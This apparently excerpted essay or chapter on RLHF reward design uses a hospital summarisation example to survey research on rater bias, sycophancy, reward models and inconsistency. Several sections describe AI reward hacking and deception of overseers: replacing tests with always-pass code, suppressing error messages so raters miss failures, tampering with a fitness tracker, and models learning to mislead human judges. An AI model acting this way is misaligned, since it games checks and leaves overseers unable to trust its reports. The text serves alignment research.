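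Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. They answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and generally wanted candidates for the rating work to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Coyne classifies the work of Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, also from 2022, as a case of evidence. They mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement.

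Some of these accounts undermine each other when combined. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing methods that learn from human feedback, required raters to qualify on 25 questions chosen because most of the researchers agreed on the answers, then instructed them to decide by their own preference. A hospital that selected its patient panel this way would mislead people if it announced that patients had made the decision. Coyne calls this *misattribution* and warns that it can appear to shift responsibility for harm to the raters while the designers keep control.

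Coyne proposes splitting broad qualities such as "helpful" into parts and choosing the raters for each part separately. Radiologists could check the hospital's summaries for accuracy, a sample of patients could judge their clarity, a panel could decide about small risks, and the hospital could set the tone itself. This seems sensible, but it produces several scores that someone has to combine. Coyne acknowledges this but replies that a single overall judgement also contains weights, even though they are hidden. The hospital is therefore choosing weights again, as it did with its first formula, but it can now at least ask who should choose them.

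### What a comparison measures

Even if the hospital picks the right people and asks a clear question, those people may not choose in the way the fitting formula assumes. For behaviour that unfolds over time, the usual formula assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question this with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second car loses any reward within its clip, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip, although most would presumably prefer the second.

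Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best available course. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$

where $V^*$ is the best return that anyone could still get from a given situation.

They tested the idea with a game in which a van makes a delivery on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and an ordinary move costs $1. If the van is ten moves from its destination, the best possible return is $50 − $9 = $41. Two moves in the right direction cost $2 and leave a best return of $43, so the regret is 41 − (−2 + 43) = 0. Two moves in the wrong direction also cost $2 but leave a best return of only $39, so the regret is 4. If people judge clips of these moves by summed reward,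 they should be evenly split between the two. If they judge by regret, 98% should choose the clip in which the van moves in the right direction.

Participants learned the rules by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. They measured how well each formula predicted choices that they hadn't used to fit it. The loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means regret gave a probability of roughly 57% to the choices people made, and summed reward gave roughly 54%. Regret described the choices better, but neither formula predicted individual choices very well. Policies trained with the regret formula also tended to do better in the game.

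The participants knew exactly what everything was worth. Knox and colleagues point out that the regret formula assumes people can recognise the best course of action, which is less likely when they lack expertise, like patients who don't know that a follow-up scan is due.

### Means mistaken for ends

If people look ahead when they choose but the formula assumes that they don't, the fitted reward will count progress toward a goal as success. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't reveal whether she enjoys vegetables or only wants to be healthy. If she enjoys them, her AI assistant should cook them more often, but if she only wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

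Mixing up the two may sound harmless, since an agent that gets credit for useful steps should still take them. Marklund and colleagues show with a small example that it can produce the worst possible behaviour. The agent moves between three situations:

- A *common state* has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds only occasionally.
- The *means* has a reward of −1. From here the agent can stay or move on.
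- The *end* has a large reward, say 20. The agent then returns to the common state.

Suppose the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full round takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. The agent loses 1 at the means and gains 20 at the end, so it earns 19 per round, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best it can do. The worst it can do is reach the means and stay there, losing 1 at every step.

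Now suppose the fitted reward gives the means a score of 1, only a twentieth of the reward for the end, because people were pleased to see the agent on its way. Under the fitted reward, a full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but staying at the means earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the fitted reward will therefore stay at the means forever, losing 1 at every step under the true reward.

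The agent's behavior depends on how long it has to wait in the common state. If it needed only 15 steps on average to leave, a full round would take 17 steps and score about 1.24 per step, so the agent would keep going to the end even with the faulty score.

Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to the worst policy if the end is valuable enough and the wait long enough. They also prove that the standard way of fitting rewards can cause the confusion. If people judge each step by its reward plus the best future it leads to, a model that assumes they look only at the reward will learn how promising each situation is instead of how good it is in itself. This result holds when the model is fitted to unlimited comparisons of single steps. With longer clips, the model learns a blend of the two.

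Similar behaviour has occurred in real training. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward fitted to human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and its authors don't expect real reward models to mix means and ends so neatly. They expect trouble when progress is easy to repeat but success is not. An assistant that writes one summary and stops can't collect the same credit twice, but one that talks with patients for months could, such as their hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist asks the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and later for longer. A cured patient leaves, so an AI that gets credit for each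 successful minute could keep asking for one minute and never ask for more.

Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a possible fix, in which the designer assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward plus the value of the situation where it ends, and fits both quantities to their choices. If two clips start in the same situation and actions have predictable results, this formula predicts the same choices as regret, because the starting value cancels out. But neither formula corrects a rater's mistaken expectations, such as the belief that patients will understand a summary.

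### Measuring what happens instead

Rewards can be based on results, such as whether patients understand an explanation, instead of a judge's prediction of those results. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that current language models depend too much on "human prejudgement". When an expert approves health advice before anyone has followed it, a system trained on that approval can't discover strategies that the expert doesn't recognise as good. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences. A health assistant could learn from the user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. People can still provide the score, for example by reporting how a cake tasted instead of judging the recipe.

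The hospital could give patients a short quiz after they read their summary, or record whether they return for the follow-up scan. But if 80% return after an accurate summary and 92% after one that exaggerates the risk of cancer, a reward for attendance would favour the exaggerated summary. The reward would also take six months to arrive and depend on many things besides the text, such as whether the patient could get time off work.

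Silver and Sutton know that no single measurement captures what a user wants. They suggest that a network could select and combine measurements to suit the user's goal, and that the user's satisfaction could be used to correct it. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) replies that this doesn't help if every available combination leads to bad behaviour. An agent that is rewarded for the steps a fitness tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward also depends on the user's feedback, the agent has a reason to force the user to give positive feedback.

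In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that if the reward depends only on visible behavior, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. He expects agents to learn to avoid getting caught. This concern is partly an extension of the older worry about reward tampering to any measurement that an agent can influence.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with future agents that learn mostly by reinforcement and plan far ahead. In April 2025 he thought language models still got most of their behaviour from human text, though he saw a small and growing amount of ruthless behaviour as reinforcement learning played a larger role. But even without a scheming agent, ordinary training on attendance will make frightening summaries more common if they bring more patients back.

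### Automatic checks and model judges

Automatic checks work best when a program can verify whether an answer is right. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. No group of raters could have checked that many, and confident writing doesn't affect a proof checker's results. Tests can score code similarly, but Byrnes notes that an agent may get a high score by replacing the tests with code that always reports success.

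A program could check that the hospital's summary contains "6 mm", "left breast" and "six months". This would catch a summary that left out the follow-up scan, but it would also pass one that described coming back in six months as optional.

Designers can use another language model to score qualities that a simple program can't check. Coyne describes this as a major new trend, because early studies found that it performs about as well as human feedback, or better, on benchmarks and costs much less. In one version, *constitutional AI*, people write a list of principles and a model judges which outputs follow them.

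A *rubric* makes the same idea more detailed by giving each requirement its own points. For the nodule report, the hospital could give three points for stating when the next scan is due, two for saying that the lump is probably benign, and one for explaining every medical term. A friendly summary that leaves out the scan could score at most three out of six. The hospital has again written a weighted sum, but its terms are ordinary sentences, and the judge can compare every summary with the full report.

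Using a model as the judge leaves open the question of whose judgement it applies. In Coyne's terms, designers who write the principles are extending their own view. When the model applies a word such as "harmful", it draws on the text it learned from, and it is hard to say whose use of the word that text reflects. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a more representative group chooses the principles, which brings in some authority, but the model still has to apply them.

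The hospital can test a model judge by comparing its choices with people's. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) make this comparison for reward models and language models in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They point out that in practice the algorithms' preferences determine what the trained model writes, even when those preferences are less accurate than people's. Van Roy mentions that a model could choose and give a short reason, so that a person only has to agree or disagree. That would save the hospital time, provided its reviewers didn't simply accept every plausible reason.

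### Putting the goal into words

Current language models can understand a goal explained in words, which Legg and Hutter assumed would ask too much of an agent. The hospital can write, "Explain this report to an adult with no medical training, and always say when the next appointment is due." It can add exceptions and reasons, and cover rare findings that no rater has seen. Anyone at the hospital can read the instruction and object to it, and the hospital can change it without collecting thousands of new comparisons.

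If the assistant already follows such instructions reliably, the hospital may not need to train it. But models such as InstructGPT learned to follow instructions partly through reward.

Reward also remains useful when instructions alone aren't enough. A network can't adjust its parameters in response to a sentence such as "be no more alarming than the finding warrants". The hospital could write example summaries for the assistant to imitate, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each summary the assistant writes itself in order to improve them. A judge has to read the sentence and the summary to produce that number, so a written goal often enters training as an instruction to the judge.

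In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that badly specified rewards will become a serious problem again in future systems, because designers write reward functions in code and not in natural language. A model judge can apply principles written in plain English, but Byrnes argues that putting a second learning system like this inside the reward function may change how an agent games the reward but won't stop it from doing so. The agent still receives the judge's score, whether or not the judge has applied the principle as intended. For the nodule report, the judge would have to decide whether "There is a small chance that it is cancer" is more alarming than the finding warrants, and the written principle doesn't settle that.

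## Finding where raters are wrong

Whoever judges the hospital's summaries will make mistakes, and so will a language model that judges in their place. Some mistakes do little harm. Suppose the assistant writes one accurate summary and one false one, and careful judges would prefer the accurate one 90% of the time. If carelessness then flips 30% of the labels at random, the accurate summary still wins

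$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$

or 66% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66, but the ranking stays right, and more labels make it more certain. A majority of five such raters picks the accurate summary 78% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so almost always.

Now suppose the false summary contains a confidently stated fabrication that most raters miss, so that 70% of them choose it. A majority vote among five raters picks the false summary 84% of the time, and a vote among 101 picks it almost always. Adding raters makes the wrong answer more likely to win, which is why De Font-Reaulx's convergence result requires a signal that is right on average.

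The usual quality check, which measures how often raters agree, doesn't distinguish careless raters from deceived ones. Two of the careless raters agree 55% of the time, and two of the deceived ones 58%. A hospital that relied on agreement would trust the deceived raters slightly more, even though their data is worse. To find a mistake that raters share, the hospital needs to compare their ratings with a source that doesn't make the same mistake.

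### Agreement and flattery

Chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, which is called *sycophancy*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. In one experiment, they asked a question and responded to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

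"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model using these features predicted people's choices correctly about 71% of the time on new pairs, roughly as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. But raters also preferred truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

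In a further experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and received a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, or a persuasive reply that agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction did better, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

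Crowdworkers usually chose the reply that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the user being flattered, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. Some of their apparent preference for flattery is therefore probably ignorance of the answer.

Agreement can also be correct. If a patient writes, "So this is probably harmless?", and it is, a good assistant agrees. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account by labelling both whether a user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. For three collections of human choices, they calculated how often the preferred reply agreed more than its rival, minus how often it agreed less:

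| Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (the Anthropic data) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The figures are percentage points. The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreeing was right. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, since its users clearly favoured replies that endorsed bad moral claims. The three collections differ in their raters, prompts and instructions, so the table can't show which of these made the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even well-judged data can mislead a reward model. If many of the users' claims are valid, the model may learn that agreeing with the user is rewarded in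 general.

A model judge can have the same bias. The same researchers trained a small language model on scores from judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained on scores from judges whose instructions played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. Stressing values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

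The hospital can look for this bias by changing only what the patient says. It could attach "I'm sure it's nothing" to a report, then replace it with "I'm sure it's cancer", and have the reward model score the same summary for accuracy each time. If the score changes, the patient's opinion has influenced it.

As a simple fix, Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before every text the reward model scored. They had a model write 4,096 flattering replies to each misconception and let different judges pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the original reward model's pick was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The request for truth helped only somewhat. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and rebalancing the data to include enough cases where the user needs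 correcting.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

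The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on replies. OpenAI considers these votes useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the added reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much effect the votes had on their own.

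Before the release, some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. The trial couldn't have caught the problem, since its users were the same kind of people, judging at the same moment whether they liked what they had just read. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

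### A confident tone

Raters can also prefer a summary because it sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or with authority. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the outputs, and another marked their errors. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

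Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially when the text was assertive. They thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and claimed less. Assertive texts also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, although this may be because good answers sound more assured.

These raters were paying attention. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers slipped in replies that belonged to a different question, and raters marked them down more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors in those replies, even though putting a reply under the wrong question doesn't make it less factual. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other judgments. When raters gave a single mark for quality, a refusal to answer lowered it far more than a factual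 error did.

The hospital could have radiologists audit a random sample of labels against the original reports, since checking whether raters pay attention is not enough. If raters wrongly approve 20% of summaries, an audit of 300 will usually give an estimate between about 15% and 25%. The audit should report error rates for confident and cautious summaries separately, because an average over both would hide the effect of tone.

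Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-paid raters, or carefully combining the ratings of several people, but they didn't test either. Combining ratings won't help much if confident writing fools most people. A more direct remedy is to split the judgement, as Coyne proposes, so that nobody has to rate the truth of something they can't check.

### Length and layout

Reward models often favour long answers. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) reported that reward model scores correlated strongly with length and that training on those scores consistently made outputs longer. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The study's researchers attributed this preference to ChatGPT's verbose and chatty style.

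Length is harder to judge than tone because a longer summary may be better, for example when the extra words mention the follow-up scan. To separate the effect of length from that of content, the hospital can have an editor make padded copies by adding 50 words with no new information for the patient. If raters choose the padded copy over the original 60% of the time, padding is worth a score gap of 0.41, the same as mentioning the follow-up scan in the earlier example.

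The hospital could then give length its own term when it fits the reward model:

$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \lambda(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$

where $\ell$ is the number of words. The padded pairs give $\lambda = 0.41/50$, or about 0.008 per word. The hospital keeps this term while fitting, so that it absorbs the raters' liking for length, and drops it when scoring new summaries. Estimating $\lambda$ from ordinary pairs would be a mistake, because the term would also absorb the value of the extra information that longer summaries tend to contain.

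The same method works for layout. If identical sentences win more often as a bulleted list with bold headings, the hospital knows how much raters favor the formatting. It then has to decide whether that preference is a bias, since patients may find a list easier to read.

### The state a rater is in

The same person may judge differently after six hours of reading distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They first calculate how much this would change the overall preference for a reply. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters in such a state, and the state changes their chance of preferring the reply by $\delta$, the overall change is $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a reply that would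 have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%, which gives it a score advantage of 0.12.

That advantage is small, but training can magnify it. The best policy multiplies the odds of the favoured reply over the other by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\beta$ is 0.1, those odds become about 3.3 times as high.

Raters who share a workplace may also rate badly on the same days. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey statistics, $1 + (n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the number of people in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between their answers. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and $\rho$ is 0.1, their labels carry as much information as those of about 48 independent people. The correlation makes the size of the bias much harder to estimate, though it doesn't enlarge the bias.

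All these inputs are illustrative. The evidence that data workers suffer strain comes mostly from content moderation, where people spend their days looking at violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that evidence about people who compare chatbot replies is limited. They propose a hypothesis and a way to test it, but nobody has yet shown that the effect exists or how large it is. Their planned pilot study would only check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable.

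Whoever employs the raters can test the idea more easily. The hospital could show some pairs twice, once at the start of a shift and once at the end, and see whether the choices drift in one direction. If they do, it could compare days with many cancer reports to days with few. Testing the reward model on fresh labels from the same exhausted raters would not reveal the drift, because those labels would contain it too. Breaks, support and a limit on distressing cases are worth having for the raters' sake, but there is no evidence yet on how they affect the labels.

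### What raters cannot see

An attentive, rested and unbiased rater can still be wrong about something they didn't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while the rater reads only a log of its commands. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages.

An example with invented values shows why training would encourage this. Suppose the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 6 to the user, a failure with an error message is worth −4, and a failure with the message suppressed is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. On average, leaving the messages on is worth $(6 - 4)/2 = 1$ to the user, and suppressing them is worth $(6 - 6)/2 = 0$.

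After a suppressed failure, the rater sees a log with no mention of the installation. The installation may have failed, or the assistant may never have tried it, which would be worth 0. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, the silent log looks worth −1.2. Suppressing errors then seems to be worth $(6 - 1.2)/2 = 2.4$, while honest logging still gets 1. The rater would have to suspect a hidden failure behind at least two thirds of silent logs for suppressing errors to stop looking better than honest logging.

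Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that training finds a policy which looks best to the rater but isn't. Compared with a truly best policy that the rater underrates, the trained policy must show what they call *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. Deceptive inflation means making the rater overestimate the results more. Overjustification means sacrificing real value to keep the rater from underestimating the results. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly hour with an adviser proving how much work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

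Both could happen at the hospital. A soothing summary that leaves out the follow-up scan would be deceptive inflation. If patients are suspicious of short summaries, the assistant may learn to list every normal finding to show it was thorough, which makes the important one easy to miss. Either can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as the score rises when the rater's impression improves.

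One remedy is to include the rater's limited view in the fitting formula, so that a good rating for a silent log counts as a rating of what the rater thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where the ordinary method had failed. It found the best policy in three, one of them by luck, and failed in the fourth because the ratings didn't contain the information it needed. The method also requires knowing what raters believe when they see nothing, which is hard to learn and differs from person to person.

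Letting some raters see everything is simpler. If radiologists who have the original report judge a tenth of the pairs, the hospital can measure how often their choice differs from the patient's. Lang and colleagues mention combining cheap judgements based on partial information with expensive ones based on full information, as an alternative to modelling raters' beliefs.

### Do people accept more wrong answers after training?

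Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the consequences with real people. They trained language models to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct.

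| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, model of earlier judgements on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, model of Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs had barely become more accurate, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and contradicted themselves less often when defending a wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The judges spent at least as much time on these outputs as on the earlier ones.

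However, the study has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 during training. In more than 85% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. Because the policy couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the policy could only learn to sound persuasive.

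Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, but used the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories as before but kept the newer model, accuracy fell to little better than guessing. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, the other story experiment, or the programming experiment, in which the cuts affected about a third of the problems.

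Wen and colleagues showed that people can become easier to fool as training proceeds, since real judges accepted more errors. Their evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect is much weaker. Their story experiments are closer to an extreme case of what Lang and colleagues describe, in which the judge sees the argument and none of the facts. The rerun also provides some of the best evidence for a remedy, because giving the judge and the policy the full text turned a failure into a large gain. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the trained models also misled people far less often.

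Other kinds of help for raters include a second model that criticises the output, two models that debate it, and automatically written test cases. Wen and colleagues point out that few studies have tried these on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here. In their own tests, a method that detects bad code from a network's internal activity did little better than guessing on programs that had become misleading through training. In earlier work, the method had found deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly.

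### Learning from a corrupted score

In all these errors, the system receives the wrong number as its reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied what a learner can do about this in general in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, every situation has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a *corruption function* turns it into the reward the learner observes. In one of their examples, a program playing a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but it never finished a race.

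If there is no limit on how rewards can be corrupted, no learner can be guaranteed to do well. For any world, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, and the corruption function differs so that the learner observes exactly the same rewards. Whatever the learner does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Every learner's worst-case loss is therefore at least half as large as the worst learner's.

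In the hospital's case, patients like soothing summaries because the summaries are good in one world and because they are bad in the other. Ratings alone fit both worlds. The hospital can rule out the second, which sounds absurd, only by using knowledge of patients that isn't in the ratings.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can still fail even if it knows that only a few situations are corrupt and treats its reward as evidence about the true reward (the evidential reading). Such a learner explores, settles on the situation whose score looks most promising, and can't tell if that situation is corrupt. With ten situations that might be corrupt, it can permanently lose up to 90% of the achievable reward. Treating the score as evidence protects a learner only if other evidence can contradict the score.

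In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner gets feedback about a situation only while it is in that situation. If the feedback there exaggerates the reward, the learner has no other report to check it against. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets the learner find out about one situation while it is in another. If at most $q$ situations distort the feedback, the learner can trust the majority of more than $2q$ reports from different situations, or a single report from a situation known to be safe. When at most one situation distorts feedback, the majority method needs three reports.

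A patient who rates a summary just after reading it, still relieved by its tone, is in the same position as the lagoon. The hospital could also ask the patient's doctor, and ask the patient again at the follow-up appointment. The best argument for delayed feedback is that the later judgement comes from outside the situation the summary created. But the majority rule works only if the distortion depends on the judge's situation and not on what is being judged. If the doctor trusts confident prose, and the patient does both times, combining their three reports won't correct the error. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgement probably needs different assumptions from a faulty sensor.

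### Mistake or preference?

Every test so far has needed some outside standard, such as a radiologist's verdict or the patient's later opinion. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it is impossible to work out from people's choices alone what they want and where they make mistakes. Behaviour depends on both what people want and how they try to get it, and many different combinations of the two produce the same behaviour.

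Suppose 70% of patients choose the summary that leaves out the follow-up scan. They may want complete information and not notice that the scan is missing, or they may notice and prefer not to be reminded of it. The recorded choices are the same in both cases, but an assistant should treat the two groups of patients very differently.

Observing people in more situations closes other gaps in what their choices reveal, but not this one, because each explanation can also account for the new choices. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one, and that a system acting on them could do very badly. They conclude that the designer needs a "normative" assumption, a judgement about what should count as a mistake, which no amount of observation can supply.

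The hospital makes such an assumption whenever it corrects a label. It could point out the missing scan to the patients who chose the shorter summary and ask them to choose again. If only 20% keep their choice, most people would say that the others made a mistake the first time. That conclusion depends on the assumption that an informed choice is a better guide than an uninformed one, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the data. An audit by radiologists would also have counted the 20% as wrong, even though they still preferred not to read about the scan once they knew about it.

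## Handling raters who contradict themselves and each other

The patients who kept their choice after learning about the missing scan want something different from those who changed their minds, but the reward model has to give that summary one score for everybody. The argument for reward signals was based on a single judge with consistent goals, and a few hundred raters with their own tastes and moods don't fit that assumption well.

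### How often raters agree

Two people who choose at random agree half the time, so 50% is the baseline. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reports that raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other on 73%. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest, and it reached about 95% after they discussed a comparison.

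*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who hadn't taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so careful selection doesn't guarantee more agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time.

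Some of this disagreement comes from asking raters for a single overall verdict. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall verdict. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Two patients may agree on which summary is clearer and which is more complete, but disagree on which is better overall.

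The OpenAI team found that taking the majority label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. It still usually collected one label per pair, because three labels on one pair cost as much as one label on each of three pairs. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't improve the reward model.

### How often raters agree with themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect if people waver most when the options are close in quality.

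In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined cases in two existing datasets where one person had rated two very similar items from 0 to 100. They counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. Ratings were inconsistent in 20% of 683 cases in PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, and 36% of 673 cases in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were. Some of the PluriHarms requests differed in substance, so not every gap there is a contradiction. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to one request for help defeating a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

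Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such ratings don't record a preference. People may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a *non-attitude*. They may form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out, or misread the task. Among 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave an identical exchange clearly different scores, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as opinions formed on the spot and 4 as misreadings. Only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These counts are rough because they depend on how the researchers read each case.

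Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of noise would not be enough, because inconsistent answers need different treatment depending on their cause. The hospital should discard answers from people with no opinion, but if an answer depends on the wording, it should improve the question.

Discarding inconsistent raters can also change which prompts the majority judges harmful. In PluriHarms, it reversed the majority's judgement for 18.6% of prompts, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. But part of the effect may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency filter tends to keep strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown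 whether such filtering improves a reward model.

### What an agreement rate can show

Suppose the hospital finds that two patients who judge the same pair agree 68% of the time. At least three quite different situations would produce that figure:

| Situation | Two patients agree | One patient agrees with their earlier answer | How the pairs split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants the same thing but picks it only 80% of the time | 68% | 68% | Every pair 80–20 |
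| 36% of pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses | 68% | 68% | Some 100–0, others 50–50 |
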